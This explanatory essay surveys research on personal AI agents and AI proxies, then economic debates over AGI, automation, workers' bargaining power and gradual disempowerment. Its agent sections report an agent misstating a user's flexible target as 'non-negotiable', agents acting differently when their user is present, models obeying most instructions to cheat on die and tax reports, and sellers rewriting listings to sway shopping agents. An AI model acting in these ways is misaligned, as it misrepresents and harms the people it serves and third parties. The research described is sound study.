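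Other authorities restrict the use of AI before any decision is made. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibited the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments, though it allowed approved tools for tasks such as translation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act similarly treats the final decision in court as a human activity. Such rules protect the judge's formal role, but Green's objection also applies to them, since a judge who must sign many drafts quickly may contribute little beyond her signature.

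A court could instead offer the parties a choice between an immediate automated decision and a later hearing before a judge. A passenger who is owed €300 might choose the quick decision. But the airline would face the same program in thousands of cases and could learn which excuses succeed. The passenger would probably use it only once, so the court would have to check whether airlines were winning more often as they gained experience.

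## Personal AI agents: choices people make for themselves

In every case so far, someone made a decision about someone else. A person who asks an AI agent to choose her flight delegates her own decision, so she is both the principal and the person it affects. An agent is a program that takes steps towards a goal its user has set. Most current agents use a language model to open web pages, fill in forms and send messages.

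Agents can book travel, order groceries, pay online, bargain over a purchase and draft a reply to a landlord. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that people could buy products inside ChatGPT. An agent that lists three flights only supports its user's decision, while one that buys the ticket automates it. Agents can also trade badly. One that ran a small shop for a month set some prices below cost, and customers easily talked it into discounts.

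### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

People were most willing to hand over travel (an average rating of 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of ratings were for no automation at all. They disagreed most visibly about personal finance, where 19% of ratings were for no automation and 17% were for handing over the entire task.

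Trust in the agent was the best predictor of these answers. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. All the participants had used AI before and 62% viewed it favourably, so the public as a whole would probably choose less automation. Participants were also rating short descriptions, and might answer differently after experiencing an agent's mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

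According to Wheeler and colleagues, many people wanted the agent to do the work but leave the decision to them. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". However, only about 9% of the written answers explicitly asked to review or approve what the agent did, while 48% asked it to carry out the task.

### When to use an agent with different aims

It can be sensible to use an agent whose aims differ from its user's, just as people employ financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay because the advice is worth more than the fee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They weigh an agent's accuracy about the facts, its alignment (how closely its aims match the user's) and its reach (the options it has that the user lacks).

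They first consider a user who lets the agent make every decision. Even if she and the agent share the same aims, she must trust its estimates completely. If she learns only that it expects an option to be worth at least €50, she must expect at least €50 too, and the same must hold for every option and amount. If their aims may differ, she must also agree with the agent about which of any two options is better, once she knows what it believes and wants. A single disagreement breaks this condition. If she would still prefer the train when the agent would book the plane, she does worse by letting it choose between them.

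Most people want to hand over only some decisions, and for these an agent can be much less faithful and still be worth using. Suppose a woman needs a hotel for the weekend. Searching alone, she finds a room worth €40 more to her than it costs. An agent can search hundreds more hotels, and the best room it finds is worth €70 more than it costs. But its maker earns commission from a hotel chain, and one time in four the agent books the chain's room, which is worth only €10 more than it costs. She gains €55 on average by using the agent, compared with €40 by searching alone, so she should use it even though it sometimes serves its maker instead of her.

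Now suppose she needs a two-year phone contract. The figures are the same, except that the contract that earns commission is worth €60 less to her than it costs. Her average gain from using the agent falls to €37.50, which is €2.50 less than she would gain by choosing for herself. The agent is as capable and as biased as before, but its bias now does more damage. She could tolerate it favouring its maker in up to half of all hotel searches, but in only about 23% of searches for a phone contract. If she values the time the agent saves her at more than €2.50, though, she should still use it.

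Better information may also fail to make up for different aims. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. She can instead let Bob decide, after he gets a hint that rules out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box shut whenever only the loss of 5 and the gain of 3 remained possible, and she would gain 2.33 on average. But opening the box is worth 4 more to Bob than to Alice half the time, and 3 less the other half. He therefore sometimes opens the box when she would want it left shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. As a result, she gains only 1.92 on average, less than if she always opened the box herself.

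To use this account, a person needs to know roughly how often the agent will favour someone else. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn this by trying it on low-stakes decisions. That works only if she can recognise a bad choice, which is hard when, for example, a traveller never sees the better room the agent passed over. Researchers can find out more by giving many agents the same choice and changing one detail at a time.

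### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

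All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but they also favoured the top row. For a product that Claude bought 4.5% of the time in the bottom right-hand corner, moving it to the middle of the top row made a purchase about five times as likely. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to 8% or 9%. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

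Sellers can take advantage of these habits. The researchers asked another AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. In three quarters of the tests the change was not statistically significant, but in one the share rose by almost 24 points.

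People also favour products at the top of a page and trust a shop's endorsements. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show that agents shop worse than people do. The choice of agent made a large difference to what was bought. Claude bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A user could have given the same instruction before and after the update and received a different product.

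The agents in the main experiment knew nothing about the shopper, so they could not base their choices on her preferences. When the researchers told them to put price first, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's endorsement, although some of the position effect remained. A user therefore keeps more control over the decision if she tells the agent what she cares about.

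Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, found something similar for a more important choice than a watch. In 4,500 runs, five AI models chose how much a person should work. Each option listed the weekly hours, after-tax income, fatigue and unmet needs, and a score for how good the option was for that person. When the models' only task was to serve the person, they always chose the option with the highest score. When the researchers added a conflicting aim, Claude still mostly chose the highest-scoring option, GLM moved mostly towards lower incomes and GPT-mini mostly towards higher ones. A user who knew that her agent had a second aim could not have predicted whether it would make her work too much or too little.

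The perfect record also depended on the models being given the score. When they had only the underlying facts, their rankings hardly ever matched it. They served the person faithfully once somebody else had judged the payoffs, which is the part of the decision a busy user might most want to skip.

### Agents that bargain

In a negotiation, an agent has to represent its user's wishes to someone who wants something else. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents that bargained with and without a user present. The agents had the same private information in both conditions. With a user present, their opening offers were on average 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive, and they conceded in smaller steps. The effect on opening offers varied between games and was reversed in one.

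More aggressive openings tended to go with higher payouts, so a user might welcome the change. But some agents misrepresented what their users wanted. One user told her agent that a target mattered but could be missed if necessary, and asked it not to set a firmer limit of its own. The agent still told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". If the other side had walked away, the user would have lost a deal she was willing to accept and might never have learned why.

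The other party to a deal may also use an agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examines consumers' agents bargaining with sellers' agents. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments of this kind as evidence that people who rely on weaker models can systematically lose money. Two customers who would haggle equally well in person could pay different prices because only one can afford a good agent.

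### Delegation and dishonesty

An agent can also change what its user is willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 people an easy opportunity to cheat. Each person saw ten die rolls in private and was paid the reported number in cents for each roll. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

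| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Choosing examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were similar among the roughly half who used it. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes cheating feel less wrong, because the user can collect the money without telling the machine to lie. The results fit this explanation, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions were inconclusive.

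People now usually instruct an agent in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI model in a die task. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for AI. In this task and another about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

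These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. In the experiments, the most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's instructions. A developer would have to write a separate ban for every way of cheating, which is impractical.

A human assistant can use her own judgement and refuse to lie for her employer. An agent that does whatever it is told removes that check, even if its user is no less honest than before. Makers could offer more scrupulous agents, but people would have to keep choosing them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which a moral AI agent increases cooperation at first, but then makes cooperative preferences rarer, which undermines demand for the agent.

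### When many people use the same few agents

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) looks beyond harms to individuals, such as a traveller who gets a worse room because of a biased hotel search, to what happens when large numbers of people rely on a few models. Training and company decisions shape which outcomes a model treats as good, and its users have no say in this. For example, someone might ask a model whether to take a better-paid job far from her ageing parents. If the model leans towards careers, she may take its answer for neutral advice, though she would probably discount the same advice from a friend she knows to be ambitious.

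Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's other concern is that people's choices will become alike. Suppose 1,000 visitors to a town each ask the same agent for a quiet café, and it sends them all to the quietest one. The advice would have suited any one of them, but the café won't be quiet if they all go. They cite experiments in which generative AI improved individuals' stories or ideas but made them more similar to each other. They also expect a feedback loop, since later models will learn from the behaviour of people influenced by earlier ones.

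Some convergence is welcome. If every parent buys the safest car seat, the loss of variety doesn't matter. Convergence does more harm where tastes differ, where a choice gets worse as more people make it, or where the agent is wrong. If everyone's agent recommends the same faulty seat, every child is at risk, just as employers who share a screening tool can all reject the same suitable applicants.

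Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can also widen access to expertise and improve poor decisions. A tenant who has unfairly lost her deposit and can't afford a lawyer might otherwise give up, so even a mediocre letter from an AI system could leave her better off. Advice may also show people alternatives they had never considered, which would make their choices more varied. We should therefore compare the agent's advice with what each person would have done without it, which differs between the tenant and someone with a good lawyer.

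This is a good reply to anyone who wants people to avoid AI advice altogether, but a weaker one to the worry about values, because useful advice can still reflect the preferences of the AI's maker. The size of the problem is also unknown, because in most studies researchers have asked people whether they consult AI or would be willing to, and have not observed how often they act on its answers without checking.

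### Choices that matter because of who makes them

Advice that leads to better results is a clear gain when only the result matters. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three kinds of value a choice can have for the person who makes it. Choosing has instrumental value when it gets her something she will like, as when she orders from a menu. It has representative value when she wants the result to express her own taste or feelings, as with an anniversary present. It has symbolic value when denying her the choice would mean treating her as incompetent.

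Agents affect these values differently. If an agent predicts what a diner will enjoy better than she can, she gets a better dinner by letting it order, and choosing for herself no longer has much instrumental value. But if the agent picks a present for her husband, he may like the present more and learn less from it about what she had noticed and remembered. A more accurate agent could find a better present, but she still wouldn't have chosen it. An account like that of Herrmann and colleagues could include the value of her having chosen. A present worth €40 that she picked would then be better than one worth €70 that the agent picked, if her having chosen it was worth more than €30 to the couple.

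The symbolic value depends on who decided to use the agent. A woman who asks an agent to manage her household accounts can take them back the next day, and nobody has treated her as incompetent. If her children set it up because they think she can no longer cope, they have made a judgement about her, even if the agent pays the same bills.

Some economists want to count such differences as part of a person's welfare. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) draws on Amartya Sen, Joseph Raz and others to model welfare as depending on both what a person has and the conditions in which she chose it. In this model, satisfying a preference that someone else induced is worth less than satisfying one she formed herself. Perrier assumes this rather than proving it. If the assumption is right, a shopper whose agent was swayed by a seller's rewritten description may have lost some welfare even if she likes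 the product.

Some evidence suggests that people want to keep choices for themselves, but it is hard to interpret. In the later studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, even though reporting die rolls is tedious. The preference was strongest among those who had been honest, so it may reflect distrust of the agent or a wish to stay honest as much as any pleasure in choosing. Wheeler and colleagues found a small link with fulfilment, but this was an average across 45 tasks, and a few of those could matter a great deal to particular people. For example, someone who loves planning holidays has a reason not to automate travel that other people may not have.

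A user can also ask the agent for a shortlist and choose from it. This suits buying a present better than full automation does, because she still decides what the present should express. But like a manager who approves a shortlist of job applicants, she never sees the options that were left out.

### An AI proxy at the end of life

In advance care planning, people state which treatments they would want if they lost the capacity to decide. They often name a relative to speak for them, though some people have nobody to name. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that relatives and other human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

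Sim and colleagues, based in Singapore, asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train a prototype agent as their proxy. Six could not name anyone they would trust with the role. Participants told the agent, which used GPT-4o, what mattered most in their lives and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, and decided in each whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. After each decision, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

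The participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 decisions (87%), but it had matched their own choices in only 56 (75%). In the other nine of those 65, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then accepted its reasoning.

In those nine changes of mind, the agent may have pointed out something the person had overlooked, or she may have given way to a fluent argument. While she can still think it over, she has a chance to find out which. A proxy acts when she no longer can, so the 75% is the safer guide to how well this agent would have represented her. The study was small and did not ask any relatives to make the same predictions, so it does not show that the agent is more accurate than relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time.

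Nine of the 15 participants also changed their stated preferences at least once during the session, some after a scenario raised a problem they had not considered. A form signed ten years earlier would not reflect such changes, and neither would an agent that nobody had updated since.

A patient may value other things in a proxy more than accuracy. She might prefer her daughter to decide, knowing that her daughter will sometimes get it wrong, because trusting her is also a meaningful choice. If a patient has no one to trust, the decision may fall to a doctor or public guardian who has never met her, and an agent she trained herself could preserve more of her own judgement than that stranger would.

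Participants imagined that the agent could help people work out what they want, let them practise difficult decisions, defend their wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions need a human signature. A daughter who signed could notice a recommendation that did not sound like something her mother would choose. But six participants had no one they trusted, and the person signing for them might know only what the agent reported about them.

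## The goal of AI that outperforms people at most paid work

A patient who trains an AI proxy automates one kind of decision, but several leading AI companies have a much broader aim. In its charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The wording dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

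People often discuss AGI as a forecast, but it is also a proposal about what engineers should build. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most paid work, a tool that let every nurse do twice as much would not count, however much good it did, because it could not work without a nurse. The definition does not specify who would own the systems or how the people they outperform would live.

### From Turing's test to an employment test

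In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a judge could tell a machine's answers to questions from a person's. He was not proposing to replace anyone at work. The American computer scientist Nils Nilsson linked machine intelligence to paid work in 2005, when he suggested an "employment test", which a machine would pass by doing jobs that people normally do. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, quotes Nilsson's view that human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated".

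Nilsson contrasted this "strong AI" with "weak AI", which helps people. Brynjolfsson finds it unsurprising that, given those names, strong AI attracted many of the best researchers. Strong AI is also a convenient research goal, because human performance shows that a task is possible and gives researchers a score to beat.

### The case for the goal

Expert work is scarce, and many people go without it. A village with no cardiologist doesn't benefit from the high salaries cardiologists earn elsewhere. If software could do expert work cheaply, people would buy more of it and pay less for what they already buy. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* gives the example of a business that can now fix a process that used to take too much specialist time.

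In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI to improve life most through new science. That could matter more than cheaper services, since a new treatment can help everyone who ever gets the disease. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which spared people from hauling water and washing clothes by hand. Few people would give up their washing machine to bring back laundry jobs. People whose work is dull or dangerous may be glad to lose it if they still have an income.

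Altman and Pachocki, two of OpenAI's leaders, write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This role resembles the payoff judgement in the economists' models, but it is hard to reconcile with the charter's goal, because managers, editors and investors are already paid to decide what is worth doing. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would probably outperform many of them too, and a company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that didn't. People would then need a reason to keep making these decisions other than being better at them.

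### How substitution could cost workers their power

Suppose a translator is the only person at a firm who can talk to its Korean customers. The firm would lose them if she left, so she can ask for a raise or object to a bad plan. Once software translates as well as she does, the firm can refuse, even though her skill is the same. Brynjolfsson argues more generally that nobody can take away the knowledge in a worker's head, but a company can own, copy and concentrate digital knowledge.

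Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But people who contributed nothing to production would have little power to resist if the owners later decided to share less. The owners could also use the political influence that wealth brings to block any attempt to restore the old arrangement. He calls this the Turing Trap, because people without power would have no way to improve their position. As a precedent, economists proposed compensating workers who lost their jobs to free trade, but he argues that the winners gained power and went back on the bargain.

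He also argues that existing incentives favour automation too much. A manager can replace one task with a machine and measure the saving, but finding new uses for workers' skills may require reorganising the business. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was higher on wages (37%) than on long-term capital gains (20%). A company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, and a company that dismisses workers does not pay for the harm that unemployment does to their town.

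Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and horse-drawn carts, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most economic value since then has come from new goods. This is a good argument against automating only existing tasks. It is weaker against the charter's goal, because economically valuable work includes invention, and machines that outperformed Greek inventors might have discovered antibiotics.

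### Who chooses what the machines aim for

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the idea of intelligence behind this goal. They argue that people solve problems mainly by communicating, remembering together and building on each other's work, so it is a mistake to look for intelligence in a machine that works alone. They prefer technology that extends cooperation, such as Wikipedia, or does something useful that people do badly, such as AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind program that helps medical researchers by predicting the shapes of proteins.

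This may be right about human intelligence, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. AI agents can also divide up a job and share notes, so intelligence might be social even if none of the participants were people. The paper's claim that the approach is unproductive has also held up less well than its claim about power. Siddarth and colleagues describe a year in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in the development of the language model GPT-3 by an organisation with about 150 employees. They calculate that this was roughly as much investment per employee as the Soviet Union's central planning agency directed in 1975.

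They also object to the phrase "economically valuable". Caring for a parent at home is not paid work, but caring for a stranger in a nursing home is. Many well-paid skills, such as programming, did not exist a few generations ago. An engineer who targets today's paid work therefore accepts today's prices as a measure of what is worth doing, although those prices partly reflect who has money to spend.

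In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy notes that an AI system is built to maximise some objective. He argues that the main conflict is between the people who choose that objective and everyone else, rather than between people and machines. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires makes the choice. A hospital could use the same methods to find the patients who most need treatment or those who will bring in the most money. Someone has to decide what counts as good performance before either system can be said to outperform a doctor. Better engineering can't settle that decision, so Kasy wants the people affected by AI to have democratic control over its objectives.

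Democratic control also has problems. Voters disagree about objectives, and elected ministers approved the savings target behind Robodebt. But voters can remove a minister, while patients have no comparable way to remove the owner of the company that supplies their hospital's software.

Altman accepts part of this criticism. He writes that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes rather than be left to AI laboratories, and that OpenAI wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The Decoder points out that he proposes broad access for users as the alternative to concentrated power, and does not mention competing providers. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, but every house in a town can have power while a single company owns the power station, sets the price and decides whom to disconnect. Access lets each household choose how to use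 the electricity, but it doesn't give the town control of the company.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument about bargaining power beyond work. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These needs limit how badly institutions can treat people, even when their leaders aren't especially kind. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, those limits weaken.

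People could lose political influence without any machine seizing power. If a government got most of its revenue from taxing ten highly automated companies, it would no longer lose much money when its citizens were ill or badly educated, but it would lose a great deal if one of the companies left. Officials might follow the companies' wishes on planning, then on tax, then on election law, and each step would make the next harder to resist. People could still vote, but a general strike would no longer reduce the government's revenue by much.

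One objection is that governments already support many people who do no paid work. Pensioners do well in many countries because they vote, their families care about them, and most workers expect to retire. Economic need is not the only thing that makes institutions serve people. But these protections operate in societies where most adults or their relatives still work. We do not know how well they would last if almost nobody did, and a society that tried it might be unable to reverse the change.

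### Five kinds of technology

Critics of the goal usually want AI that makes workers more valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that expertise earns a high wage if it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and sort technologies into five kinds.

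| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Makes machines better at existing tasks | A faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cable | Down | No |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | A technician reads blood oxygen from a finger clip, without a laboratory test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for existing experts | Ambiguous |
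| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and install them | Up | Yes |

A tool that makes workers faster can still lower their pay. An electrician who wires two rooms a day at $100 each earns $200. With a faster tool she might wire four, but if every electrician has the tool and the price falls to $40 a room, she earns $160.

New tasks help to explain why two centuries of automation have not left people without work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs, which offered little to factory and office workers without degrees. Workers' share of the value produced in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

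Acemoglu and colleagues also give a reason employers may automate more than is good for the economy. Suppose a factory makes $1 million a year, and its skilled workers are so hard to replace that they receive $600,000 of it, leaving $400,000 for the owners. New machines would reduce the total to $900,000, but the workers would be easier to replace and would receive only $300,000. The owners would gain $200,000 by choosing the less productive method. The researchers cite 2026 research finding that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

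The economist Joshua Gans, who also worked on the models of prediction and judgement, replied that he did not know what pro-worker AI was. He sees a contradiction in the definition, because a technology that gives more people a capability also makes that capability less scarce. He compares the fourth kind of technology to education. Literate people had an advantage when few others could read, and universal schooling removed it, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers.

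Gans also doubts that anyone can classify a technology before seeing what it does. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an AI tool for planning lessons might make teachers more effective, but Gans points out that it might equally help less skilled people teach and so compete with existing teachers. He would first look for a cost that the market ignores, as it does with pollution, and then choose policies to correct it.

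His doubt is well founded, and some of their own examples support it. They describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks, and suspect that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor its delivery drivers. The assistant is potentially pro-worker because of the employer's intention, which a new manager could change. Gans's comparison with schooling is less damaging, since they don't call the fourth kind undesirable, only ambiguous, because some workers lose by it. The factory example is also the kind of market failure he asks for. A government could address it by taxing wages and capital more equally, without having to predict which tools will help workers.

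### When software can diagnose

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment many other people's work. London taxi drivers used to study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone, which lowered taxi drivers' wages but allowed millions of people to earn money by driving. By contrast, computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things people could not do, but they mainly benefited people who were already well paid.

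Diagnosis could follow the same pattern as navigation. It is perhaps the main skill that sets doctors apart. *The Turing Transformation* notes that the United States has about 760,000 doctors and 3 million registered nurses, and that many of the nurses could do more if they could diagnose.

Suppose a town has 10 specialists and 30 nurses, who each work six hours a day. A specialist charges $200 per patient for an hour of diagnosis and an hour of treatment, and so earns $100 an hour. The nurses could give the treatment but not the diagnosis, and earn $40 an hour doing other work. Then a company sells software that diagnoses as well as the specialists. Anyone who uses it needs an hour and a half per patient, because she has to explain a diagnosis she did not make. The fee falls to $110 because many more people can offer the service. The table is based on the assumption that staff receive whatever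 is left after paying for the software.

| | Before the software | Software costs $20 a patient | Software costs $50 a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 30 | 160 | 150 |
| Specialist's hourly pay | $100 | $60 | $55 |
| Nurse's hourly pay | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Daily pay of all 40 staff | $13,200 | $14,400 | $10,500 |

At $20, the specialists lose 40% of their pay, the nurses gain 50%, and more than five times as many patients get treatment. Together, the staff earn more than before, and their pay is more equal. At $50, the nurses earn no more than they did in their old work, and the specialists do better to go back to making their own diagnoses at the lower fee. Patients still benefit, but most of the specialists' lost income goes to patients and the software company. *The Turing Transformation* leaves open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to take such a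 share.

The benefit also requires a large group of people whose skills become useful once the rare skill is automated. In the formal model, if everyone is already a specialist, automating the specialism can simply reduce wages. Some part of the job must also remain for people. Driverless taxis are starting to replace the drivers for whom digital maps created work, and robots might one day give the treatment too. The argument is therefore a good defence of automating particular tasks, but not of a goal that covers most of them.

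### Recent evidence from workplaces

The evidence so far supports both sides, partly because the distinction between automation and augmentation is hard to measure. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025) reported an analysis of how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The analysis classed 57% of use as augmentation, in which the person and the AI worked together, and 43% as automation. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the difference subtle. The figures also describe conversations rather than jobs, so a nurse discussing a case with Claude would count as augmentation even if her employer had just dismissed the specialist she used to ask.

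In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation's work Claude could do, adjusting for its success rate. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and of database architects, who are much better paid. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would expect automating these two kinds of work to affect inequality quite differently. Claude succeeded less often at tasks that take people longer, which gives some support to those who expect AI to take over individual tasks sooner than whole jobs.

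Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of translators in the United States has fallen modestly as software has improved. They also describe a 2025 study of food delivery in China, where drivers often have to phone customers to get into a building. Drivers with impaired hearing received worse reviews until their platform added a chatbot that converted between speech and text, after which the gap closed. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker AI, but it worked by automating a task that other drivers did themselves, much as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would predict.

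A Schneider Electric tool for electricians and engineers is said to have halved the time engineers take to write maintenance reports. Nobody has data on how it affected their wages. This gap is common in the debate because firms measure time saved more readily than who gained from it.

### AI research as a test case

AI companies are testing the goal on their own staff's work. The evidence comes almost entirely from the companies themselves, which have an interest in their models' progress and in the impression that people remain in control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later.

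A company could also measure the share of its research projects that AI leads, but this would not show how much human work has disappeared. AI's share would be 20% if it took over 20 of the 100 projects that people led, but it would also be 20% if people kept all 100 and AI led another 25.

OpenAI's figures have a similar limit. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people use many agents at once, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. It also reports that several teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. Like the nurses in the earlier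 example, the researchers can do more without a specialist, and the specialists have lost part of their role.

In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If so, the company has automated much of the execution but still relies on people to judge the value of outcomes. But an agent that runs 50 experiments and reports the best five influences what its supervisor can choose, like software that gives a manager a shortlist of job applicants.

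The remaining human work also becomes the obvious thing to automate next. Suppose a programmer used to spend nine hours writing code and a colleague spent one hour checking it. If AI reduces the writing time to almost nothing, the whole process gets at most ten times faster, because the check still takes an hour. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in a race can hire more reviewers, check less carefully or let AI do the checking, and only the first keeps people as involved as before.

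The Decoder also describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. This would satisfy OpenAI's statement about priorities but would be an extreme case of the concentration that Siddarth and colleagues fear. Knowing that people set the priorities doesn't tell us how many do so or whom they answer to. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They also want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, which would give people outside the companies some say.

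### If machines could do everything

Several arguments on both sides assume that machines will remain worse than people at something. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, including inventing new products, the Daedalus argument would fail. New technologies would still create new tasks, but machines would do those too, so no technology could be pro-worker in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's reply would also fail, because nurses could not move into work that machines did better.

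Economists have a standard reason to think some paid work would survive. If machines are in short supply, it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This protects jobs more than wages. If a machine can tidy a garden for $2, a gardener can't charge much more than that for the same result, unless the customer wants a person to do it. Some customers would, perhaps for teaching, care or live music, but nobody knows whether they would provide enough work for everyone else.

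The criticisms about power apply even if machines have no weaknesses. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining becomes stronger as machines improve, because a worker whom nobody needs can't bargain by withholding labour. Kulveit and co-authors' argument becomes stronger in the same way. Kasy's question still applies because even a machine that can achieve any objective must be given one, and its owners may choose an objective that other people would reject. Weizenbaum's objection to machines judging people also still applies, because it concerned the grounds for a decision more than its accuracy.

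These arguments are about what a society should settle before it automates most paid work, and they don't show that people should keep doing work that machines could do better. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems and how to share their benefits and access to them fairly. If Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, people will get better terms if they settle those questions while employers and governments still need their work. A legal right to part of the income from automation, or to a vote on what the systems are for, could still be taken away later, but its holders would at least have courts and institutions to help them defend it.
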